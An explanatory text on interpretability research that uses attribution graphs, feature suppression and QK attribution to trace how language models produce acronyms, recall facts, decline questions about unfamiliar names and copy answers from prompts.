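In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but all three promote the same later features, because only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues put them in one group. Groups vary in size. The group "say D_", which promotes abbreviations with D in first place, has six features, while "say _A", for A in second place, has only one.

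The researchers tried to group features automatically, for instance by clustering those with similar decoder vectors or connections, but no method they tried produced all the groups they needed. Grouping therefore relies on judgement, and two researchers might draw different diagrams from the same graph. Manual grouping is also slow. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate that a single prompt takes an experienced user about two hours. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work.

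### Reading the finished graph

The simplified graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features promote features for its first letter in the correct position. The letter features promote a group called "say DAG", partly through another group called "say DA_", and all of these features raise the logit of "DAG".

Attention heads carry information from each word to the last position, where the feedforward layers amplify it. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that attention delivers without further processing by the feedforward layers.

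As well as finding the letters, the model has to detect that an abbreviation should come next and that it has already started. The graph contains features for being in an acronym and for an N at the start of one, and both have positive edges to "DAG".

"National" has very little influence in the graph. This is partly expected, because the prompt already includes the N, but the word could still help the model work out which words remain to be abbreviated. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph cannot show this because the attention patterns are frozen, so a word with few edges may still matter to the answer.

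### Suppressing each word

The graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model need testing. Ameisen and colleagues tested them by changing features inside the original model and checking whether later features and the output changed as expected from the graph.

This is harder with a CLT because a feature writes to many layers, and what it writes at layer 2 may already help to produce what appears at layer 3. Adding a change at both layers could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, a method called constrained patching calculates the changed feedforward outputs for a chosen range of layers in advance and holds them fixed. The model then runs normally from the end of the range, except that its attention patterns stay frozen.

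In the acronym tests, the researchers set every feature in a group to the negative of its original value rather than to zero. They explain that setting features to zero is often not enough to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

Suppressing the features for each word also suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group, as expected of a group that combines the two letters. Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at the same strength barely changed the output. Multiplying the activation of "say _A" by −5 instead of −1 did produce an effect. The paper attributes the weak result partly to this group having only one feature and acting on the output indirectly.

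These tests are weaker evidence than they might seem. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are almost certain to pass, because arithmetic determines the effect of one feature's decoder on another's encoder when attention is frozen. We therefore learn little from the drop in "say _A" when they suppressed "Analytics". Effects further along the path, such as the drop in "say DA_", are more informative, since the original model's own feedforward layers could have responded differently.

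The researchers also picked the range of layers that reduced the logit most for each group. This is reasonable for finding out whether a group can affect the output at all, but it makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. The tests support the order of the steps and the direction of each effect, but they are much weaker evidence of how much each word contributed.

### Why the prompt is an easy case

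The graph traces "DAG" to the right three words, but this prompt makes that easy. The organisation doesn't exist, so there is probably no stored answer to compete with the one in the prompt, though the weights may slightly favour "DAG" because it is a common abbreviation in computing. Each letter also belongs to a different word, so we can check the graph against the spelling.

An earlier experiment used a different method and also found that abbreviations depend on moving information from the prompt. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, tested GPT-2 Small on 800 three-letter abbreviations of randomly chosen nouns, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ". The model cannot have memorised many of these. The researchers swapped words in the prompt and copied the resulting activations, one component at a time, into a run on the original prompt. For example,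 they replaced "Lender" with "Tandem" in "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" and looked for components whose copied activations made the model less confident of the final L.

Eight attention heads, about 5% of the total, were mainly responsible for producing the acronym. Four of them attended to the start of the next word and copied its first letter, so García-Carrasco and colleagues named them "letter mover heads". The model did slightly better when they replaced the outputs of all but these eight heads with averages. The feedforward layers did not matter for the task.

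That last result differs from the graph for 18L, in which feedforward features play a large part. The difference probably comes from tokenization. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose nouns that GPT-2 splits after the first letter, so that "Cane" becomes "C" and "ane". The model also wrote its abbreviations one letter at a time, so attention could simply copy each letter. In Anthropic's example, the model appears to have read "Digital" as a single token, and it had to combine three letters into one output token.

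A token is an entry in the model's vocabulary and does not contain its own spelling. To get from "Digital" to D, 18L must have learned in training that the word starts with that letter. The convention that an abbreviation uses initials also came from its weights. So even "DAG" depended on knowledge in the weights as well as on the prompt, which determined which letters were correct.

The path from "Digital" to D resembles GPT-2's route from "Japan" to "Tokyo", although only "Digital" contains the answer. Every path in an attribution graph must start at a token or an error node, because only those nodes have no inputs. A path that starts at a word in the prompt is therefore not evidence that the word contained the answer.

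We can tell the two cases apart because we know that "Digital" contains a D and that "Japan" does not contain "Tokyo". The graph helps by showing that the intermediate features represent letters rather than, say, the names of known organisations. But this evidence depends on the labels people gave those features.

### Tools for building attribution graphs

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs. In May 2025 the company released circuit-tracer, an open-source library developed by members of its fellowship programme. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the research group Decode built the library into Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. Users can type in a prompt there, generate a graph, label and group its nodes, and test the graph by changing features.

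The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) creates output nodes for the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability or there are ten of them. It then calculates the edges, prunes the graph and opens it for labelling. It accepts ordinary transcoders as well as CLTs. A free online GPU is enough for Gemma 2 2B, and the library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. Hanna and Ameisen report that calculating a graph for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 takes a minute or two. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for larger models, including Gemma 3 27B.

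Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library for this step and used it to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. The training data, recorded activations from every layer, would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced it to around 4.

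Several groups have reproduced the method. In a joint review, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, counted over 7,000 graphs generated on Neuronpedia by 2025. They found that the graphs were generally sensible but had gaps, and that in many cases error nodes were so common that they blocked the important paths. They also described the graphs as "execution traces" of a single run. The acronym graph, for instance, shows how 18L produced "DAG" but does not establish that the model abbreviates every name in the same way.

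The standard graphs still treat attention patterns as given. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could also generate graphs with attention nodes for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. For each of these nodes, the site lists the features that contributed most to where it attends.

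## A sport and a state capital recalled from the weights

The acronym prompt contained every letter of its answer, "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues also gave 18L the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which does not contain its answer, and the model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a longer recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin".

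Both answers must depend on facts the models learned in training, so the two graphs show what recall from the weights looks like when we already know it happened.

### Two paths to "basketball"

One path in the Jordan graph starts at the words "plays" and "sport", which activate features for sport in general and features that promote naming a sport. These features raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other path starts at the name, where features for Michael Jordan activate features related to basketball, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" one.

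The start of the Jordan path is messier than the simplified diagram shows. Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" group includes features that respond to "Michael", one at layer 1 that already recognises the full name, some for other celebrities, and some that respond both to Jordan and to unrelated things. One of these features is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. In earlier posts on factual recall, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had narrowed the recall of athletes' sports to five early feedforward layers, which look up the name and map it to a sport. Both results suggest that several layers together recognise Jordan and retrieve his sport.

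Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features greatly reduced the "basketball" logit but affected the other group less. This supports the idea that the two paths run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the Jordan path also had a large effect, but these features have direct edges to the logit, so this test is as weak as that of the direct effects in the acronym graph.

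### From Dallas to Austin

A model could complete the Dallas prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues built a graph with a CLT of 30 million features to see which of these happened.

They found evidence of both. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promoted a group the researchers called "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together promoted "Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph contained a shortcut that skipped Texas.

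The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

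Swapping features provided stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and used it to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Suppression can change an answer just by disrupting the model, but disruption alone is unlikely to produce the correct capital of a different state. So the swap is good evidence that the model can use a fact in its weights to get from a state to its capital. It doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. In some of their other swaps, which involved places that are not US states, the new features had to be activated more strongly.

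Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of problem using individual feedforward neurons instead of learned features. Small sets of neurons mapped a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer, so the transcoder probably didn't introduce the intermediate state. Still, both of Anthropic's examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

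### Why no node stands for memory

As in the acronym graph, every path in these two graphs starts at a word in the prompt or at an error node. No path starts at a node for stored knowledge, because that knowledge is in the weights that turn one activation into another and is not an input to the computation.

The weights behind the edges store part of the link between "Jordan" and "basketball", and the nodes store some of it too. A feature that detects "Michael Jordan" and writes a basketball direction into the residual stream contains the association in its own encoder and decoder. The closest thing to a separate memory input would be the constant that some transcoders add to each feature, but it is the same for every prompt, so it cannot supply a fact specific to Jordan.

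A toy graph shows what this means for influence scores. Suppose the "basketball" logit takes 0.5 of its input from a basketball feature, 0.3 from a "say a sport" feature and 0.2 from an error node. The basketball feature takes 0.9 of its input from "Jordan" and 0.1 from error, and the "say a sport" feature takes all of its input from "sport". Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives:

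| Where the path starts | Calculation | Influence on "basketball" |
|---|---|---|
| "Jordan" | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| "sport" | 0.3 × 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Error | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Memory | No node | None |

The three scores would add up to 1 whatever numbers we chose, because the method divides all the influence between the tokens and error nodes. It therefore gives memory no score, even when an answer depends heavily on stored facts.

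Suppose the prompt is instead "Priya is a professional basketball player. Priya plays the sport of". The basketball feature takes 0.9 of its input from the word "basketball", and all the other numbers stay the same. The influence scores are then 0.45 for "basketball", 0.30 for "sport" and 0.25 for error. These are the same scores as in the Jordan example, although this prompt contains the answer and the Jordan prompt does not. We have to look at which word received the 0.45 to tell the two cases apart.

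The score for "sport" can also be misleading. "Sport" accounts for 0.30 of the influence on "basketball" but does not favour basketball over football. Measuring a logit against the average token does not solve this, because it removes only effects that raise all tokens' logits equally, and "say a sport" raises only those of sports.

Comparing two candidate answers is more useful here. In this example, the toy shares are edge values, and we assume that "say a sport" also adds 0.3 to "football" while the basketball feature adds −0.2. The "say a sport" feature then contributes 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 to the gap between the two logits, and the basketball feature contributes 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. If we ignore error, the preference for basketball over football depends entirely on the path from "Jordan".

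### Whether the prompt states the answer or cues it

We cannot tell the two sources apart from the numbers, so we can ask whether the words at the start of a path state the answer or only cue it. They state the answer if a reader who knew nothing about the subject could work it out from them, and only cue it if that reader would need further facts. Someone who had never heard of Michael Jordan could not get "basketball" from the first prompt, and someone who knew no American geography could not get "Austin" from the second. But anyone who can read could get "basketball" from the sentence about Priya, or "DAG" from the name of the organisation.

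Paraphrase makes it harder to tell whether a prompt states the answer or only gives a cue. "Priya shoots hoops for a living" counts as stating the answer, because a reader who knows English will understand which sport it is even though the word "basketball" doesn't appear. "Priya plays for the Chicago Bulls" counts as a cue, because the reader needs to know which sport the team plays. "Priya is a point guard" falls in between, because we could treat the meaning of "point guard" as vocabulary or as knowledge about basketball.

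The model learned what "hoops" means and who Jordan is through the same training, and both links are in its weights, with no boundary between ordinary language and fact. An edge from "hoops" to a basketball feature might look just like an edge from "Jordan". People therefore have to decide where to draw the line, and they may reasonably draw it in different places for different purposes.

A different problem arises when the model must infer the answer, as in the prompt "Priya plays either tennis or basketball. Priya does not play tennis. Priya plays". The first two sentences together imply "basketball", but the first alone supports tennis just as well. A path from the word "basketball" alone would not show why the model chose it, so we need to consider all the starting words together. The word "not" may also act mainly through the attention patterns, like "National" in the acronym prompt,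 and so have little influence in the graph.

Arithmetic is an example of inference from a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Some paths computed the approximate size of the sum, while another computed its last digit. The last-digit path included features that act as entries in an addition table. For example, one group of these features responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promoted sums ending in 5.

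When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened but the paths for approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. (Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest, so this explanation may be too neat.)

The prompt gives two numbers that add up to 95, so the answer counts as stated, even though the prompt never mentions 95 and the addition table is in the weights. This seems right if we want to know whether the specific content of an answer came from the prompt.

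However, a model may not work out an answer even when the prompt contains enough information to do so. It might have memorised "36+59=95" as a single fact, and the paths would start at the same tokens as if it had calculated the sum. The intermediate features help to distinguish the two. Separate features for last digits and approximate sizes suggest calculation, whereas a feature specific to this one sum would suggest recall.

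Many answers combine facts given in the prompt with facts the model recalls. The prompt "Priya lives in Dallas. The capital of the state where Priya lives is" includes where Priya lives, but the model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It makes more sense to ask where each fact came from than to give the whole answer a single source. If the prompt also included the fact that Dallas is in Texas, a graph could show whether the Texas features received more input from the word "Texas" or from "Dallas", which the final answer alone would not reveal.

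Longer cues can be especially easy to mistake for sources. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before answering factual questions. This reasoning rarely derived the answer in several steps and more often listed candidate answers or related facts. When the researchers extracted the facts and gave them to Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as context, the model did considerably better than it did with dummy versions. The paper calls this "factual priming", by analogy with how thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for people to remember.

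A passage that primes an answer in this way would pass the deletion test, and paths in an attribution graph might start at its words. But if the passage neither contains nor implies the answer, it has only helped the model recall something from its weights.

### Feedforward layers, attention and stored facts

Judging what the words state takes time. It would be quicker to identify the source from the model's components, treating information from a feedforward layer as coming from memory and information that passes through attention as coming from the context. Earlier research gives this idea some support. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) credits that research with showing that feedforward layers act as key-value memories, which recognise a pattern and write out the associated information. But it also says that the mechanisms of fact storage are still unclear.

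The Jordan graph is a counterexample to the simple version of the rule. Besides the paths through basketball features, the groups for "Michael Jordan" and "sport/game of" have direct edges to the "basketball" logit through attention alone. Under the rule, these direct edges would count as context, but the prompt never mentions basketball.

The direct edge from "Michael Jordan" has two possible explanations. The Jordan features may already write something about basketball into the residual stream, which attention then carries to the last position. This would resemble GPT-2's route from "Japan" to "Tokyo". Alternatively, the OV matrix may itself turn a representation of Jordan into one of basketball, in which case part of the fact is in the attention weights. Attention delivers a stored fact in both cases, but the edge is a single number that combines what the features write with what the OV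 matrix does to it, so we can't use it to determine which explanation is right.

Other research also suggests that attention layers store facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reviews earlier findings that when the relation follows the name in a prompt, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", both attention and feedforward components in deeper layers store knowledge that links the name and relation to the answer. The other half of the rule has exceptions too, as the arithmetic examples showed.

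Experiments by Hochman and colleagues show how hard it is to assign a fact to one place in a model. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and tested which layers had to process the name before the model could answer "German". They first copied the name's representation at one layer into all the later layers. If the model still answered correctly, the name needed no processing after that layer.

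They then searched for a small set of earlier layers that was enough to produce the answer. They passed the name's representation only through these layers and gave the skipped layers activations from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. To look for alternatives, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end so early. They tested 2,000 prompts on each of two models.

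| Result | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer after which the name needed no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skipped at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different path to the same answer | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the alternative path ended | 13.9 | 18.1 |

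Recall usually took several layers, and most facts had at least one alternative path, which tended to be longer and deeper. Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is simplistic to think of each fact as stored in specific feedforward layers. Their search may have missed some paths. They found the alternatives by intervening in the model, and they do not know whether the model uses them in a normal run. They also treated each layer as a unit, so their experiments don't show how much of a fact is in attention and how much is in the feedforward part.

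Alternative paths also complicate suppression experiments. An attribution graph covers one run, so it may not show a path that becomes important only when researchers block another. If they suppress a group of features and the model still answers correctly, the group may still have contributed to the original answer, because another path could have made up for its loss.

Shone and Dunlap (November 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found similar redundancy among feedforward neurons. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output and switched neurons off to test their roles. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap concluded that facts are readable even though they are spread across neurons. This supports the view that feedforward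 layers hold factual knowledge, but gives no reason to expect a single node for each fact.

One of their examples also shows why a neuron's output is not enough to identify a source. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. We need the words of the prompt to know which of these unrelated facts the model is recalling. The same neuron could presumably help produce "John" when the name comes from a document in the prompt.

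## An invented name and the features that stay silent

Michael Jordan's sport is stored in the model's weights. Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which uses a made-up name, and the model continued with "Pickleball". When they asked for Batkin's sport in the format of a chat between a person and an AI assistant, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definite record of him.

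Training on ordinary text rewards guessing a sport, because a sentence like this nearly always ends with one. Developers then train the model to act as an assistant, and this training discourages guessing. Lindsey and colleagues compared the questions about Batkin and Jordan to find out what stops the model from guessing in the first case and lets it answer in the second.

### Declining by default

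The researchers built a graph for the first token of the apology. In one path, features for sport raised the logits of various sports, much as they did for Jordan. A competing path ran through a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to respond. The second path was stronger on the Batkin prompt.

Two groups of features promoted the "can't answer" group. The first is active in almost any conversation with an assistant, so the model leans towards declining any question. The second represents unfamiliar names. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activated it, which suggests that the model also treats names as unfamiliar by default.

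On the Jordan prompt, features for Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. Some of the "can't answer" features were weaker than on the Batkin prompt, and others were inactive.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0.2 and receives these inputs:

| Input to the "can't answer" feature | Batkin | Jordan |
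|---|---|---|
| From features for an assistant conversation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| From unknown-name features | 0.6 | 0 |
| From known-answer features | 0 | −1.2 |
| Pre-activation (the sum) | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Activation | 1.5 | 0 |

The circuit may also explain "Pickleball". That prompt was plain text rather than a conversation, so the 0.9 in the first row was presumably missing, which would have made the model less likely to decline.

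### Making the model answer or decline

If known-answer features prevent the apology, activating them on the Batkin prompt should produce an answer. It did, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan prompt, which asked for a one-word answer, sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most of the interesting effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

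Similar features exist in other models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for SAE features that were active on one group and not the other. The best ones separated known from unknown entities across all four types, and the unknown-entity feature was active even on the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

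Amplifying the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Amplifying the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. In Claude, the known-answer features had the clearer effect. The experiments on both models used strong interventions, so it is hard to tell whether the models really differ.

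Ferrando and colleagues also found an effect that a standard attribution graph would miss. Certain attention heads in Gemma 2 collect facts from the position of a name, and they attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names. Attribution graphs and Anthropic's interventions both freeze the attention patterns, so neither would show this effect in Claude. The missing effect might be one reason the interventions had to be so strong.

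Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, later measured the effect at different strengths, using the average difference between Gemma-4-12B's activations for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Moving the activations in the unfamiliar direction raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Moving them in the familiar direction cut refusals about obscure or invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies instead. Random changes of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the text into nonsense, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect. However, the experiment changed every token position, including those of the answer, and Brzezinka notes that the results don't prove that the model's own familiarity signal normally controls its refusals.

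### A familiar name and a false answer

The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-author. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, the model declined.

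Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Strongly suppressing these features on the Karpathy prompt made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined. Activating them on the Batson prompt made it invent an answer. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the tendency to decline, and then guessed.

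Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that such errors can occur when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The Karpathy case is less extreme, because the model seems to have learned that he works on deep learning, which made its guess plausible, but it had not learned which papers he wrote.

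Recognising a name is far easier for models than getting the facts right. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this on four models from the Polish Bielik family. One test measured how concentrated the activity in a feedforward layer was before the model began its answer. This separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 at every model size. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen famous name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The models' answers about the 42 famous athletes were much less reliable:

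| Model size (parameters) | Athletes with all five answers correct, strict marking | Athletes answered correctly, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The strict marking exaggerates the problem because it counted some answers as wrong for being cut off. But the smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. A feature that represents familiarity could be active in all of these cases, but it would not indicate which details were true.

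Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that predict wrong answers. The best one in an earlier Gemma model was active in texts about unknown or undisclosed information, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.73. This signal is useful but much weaker than the one for familiar names in the Bielik models.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested questions about scientists and attributes models' errors to learned associations between people and particular institutions, awards, roles or fields. The Karpathy answer fits this pattern, since both Karpathy and the paper named in the answer are strongly associated with deep learning. Fame alone may not explain which false answer a model gives, because the tested models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, the error rate fell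 from 34% to 17%.

### What a false answer comes from

The outputs in the previous examples had a source in the prompt, the weights or both. "Pickleball" has neither, because the prompt does not state Batkin's sport and the weights store no facts about him. The weights supplied only general knowledge, such as which words are names of sports.

The Karpathy answer is harder to classify. The model had probably learned, correctly, that Karpathy works on deep learning and that the paper is about deep learning. The claim that he wrote the paper may not have been stored anywhere. It is reasonable to say that this answer came from the weights, but not that the model learned the claim in training.

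Closed-book questioning can't distinguish an invented answer from a remembered one. The model gave the false title with no document in the prompt, which shows that its weights can produce the title, but the test would show the same for a real memory. A false answer can also be a real memory if the training data contained the error.

Active features for Karpathy and deep learning may explain why the model chose this title over others. But the model gave a title instead of declining to answer partly because its "can't answer" features did not fire strongly enough to stop it.

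### Why the graph leaves this out

Suppose the "can't answer" feature in the invented example has a weight of 2 to the first word of an apology. The edge is the feature's activation times this weight, so it is 1.5 × 2 = 3 on the Batkin prompt and 0 × 2 = 0 on the Jordan prompt. The feature does not appear in the Jordan graph because standard graphs include only active features.

The graph can also omit the features that suppressed "can't answer". A known-answer feature may be active on the Jordan prompt, but if all it does is suppress "can't answer", it has no path to the output in the graph, so its influence score is zero and pruning removes it. The graph would show how the model arrived at "basketball" but not that the model had a tendency to decline that was suppressed.

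Attribution graphs can still show inhibition, as a negative edge, when the suppressed node remains active or is an output. *ADAG* (2026), a method for labelling graphs automatically, found a group of active neurons that suppressed the names of southern state capitals. Switching them off raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. But if inhibition silences a feature completely, that feature is missing from the graph.

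Researchers also cannot simply add every inactive feature to the graph. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Almost all the others are inactive because they have nothing to do with the prompt.

### Comparing pairs of prompts

Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking for features active on at least one of them. If a feature is active for Batkin but not for Jordan, researchers can add it to the Jordan graph and calculate its incoming edges.

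These edges still add up to the feature's pre-activation. In the invented example, they would be 0.9 from the assistant conversation and −1.2 from the known-answer features. We could see that the feature received its usual push towards declining and that the known-answer features cancelled it. For "Pickleball", the 0.9 would be missing and nothing would cancel the 0.6 from the unknown-name features. The feature would be active, but more weakly than in the Batkin conversation.

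The drawback of comparing prompts is that researchers need an idea of what they are looking for. They can normally build an attribution graph without a hypothesis and see which features matter, which Ameisen and colleagues count among the method's main benefits. But to choose a useful pair of prompts, they must already suspect that familiarity with the name is important. A pair of questions about Jordan's sport and Jordan's birthplace would probably not reveal the "can't answer" features, because the model recognises the name in both.

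The choice of names also affects what the comparison can prove. Jordan and Batkin differ in familiarity, but Jordan is also a basketball player, so many features will differ between the prompts for unrelated reasons. Researchers have to decide which differences matter and then test them by intervening. In the case of the false Karpathy answer, the researchers also knew that the title was wrong and had found a similar question that the model declined. Someone checking an unfamiliar answer may not know whether it is correct or have such a question for comparison.

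Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features and looking for inactive ones that then become active. This approach is more automatic and needs no guess about familiarity, but it could miss features with several suppressors. If three known-answer features each contributed −0.4 in the Jordan example, removing one would leave a pre-activation of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, still below the threshold of 0.2.

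Looking at connections across many prompts has a similar problem. The weight $V_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$ can be large even if they are never active together, in which case it often means nothing. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust each weight by how often the features are active together, and how strongly:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

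Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. If feature $i$ always silences feature $j$, the two activations are never both nonzero, so the adjusted weight is zero however strong the inhibition is.

A hypothesis that works for one model may also be wrong for another. Brzezinka tested the largest Bielik model, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B on real and invented Polish names. Simple classifiers could tell real names from invented ones using each model's activations, but the models never declined to answer in 1,600 responses. They may have no circuit that turns unfamiliarity into a refusal. If so, a search for suppressed "can't answer" features would find nothing, and the models' false answers would need a different explanation.

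## A copied name and a multiple-choice answer: why attention looks where it does

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for this prompt, in which direct edges run from the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. The model evidently copied the name from the prompt, but the graph does not show why the model's attention heads read from "Sally" and not from "visiting" or "sad".

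Earlier research on very small transformers had already explained this kind of copying. An induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to the token that followed the first "Aunt", then copies that token to the output. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards here, because it leaves this explanation out. It is missing because their method freezes attention patterns, which makes a graph's edges exact but leaves unexplained why heads attend where they do.

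We can guess the missing step in the Aunt Sally example, but not in every case. Ameisen and colleagues also asked the model when World War II ended and offered three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B", and the graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature active on the tokens just after it. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the war ended in 1945, so the model used knowledge stored in its weights to choose which letter to copy. The graph doesn't show this step, so someone who read only the graph would conclude that the model had just copied its answer.

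### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for explaining where heads attend, which they call QK attribution. A head first calculates a score for every position it could read from. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The score is

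$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the residual stream at the query position, where the head writes its output, and $x_k$ is the residual stream at the key position, which the head might read from. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights.

An SAE rewrites each of these vectors as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(d_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

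where $i$ runs over the features active at the query position, $j$ runs over those active at the key position, $a$ is a feature's activation and $d$ its decoder vector. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

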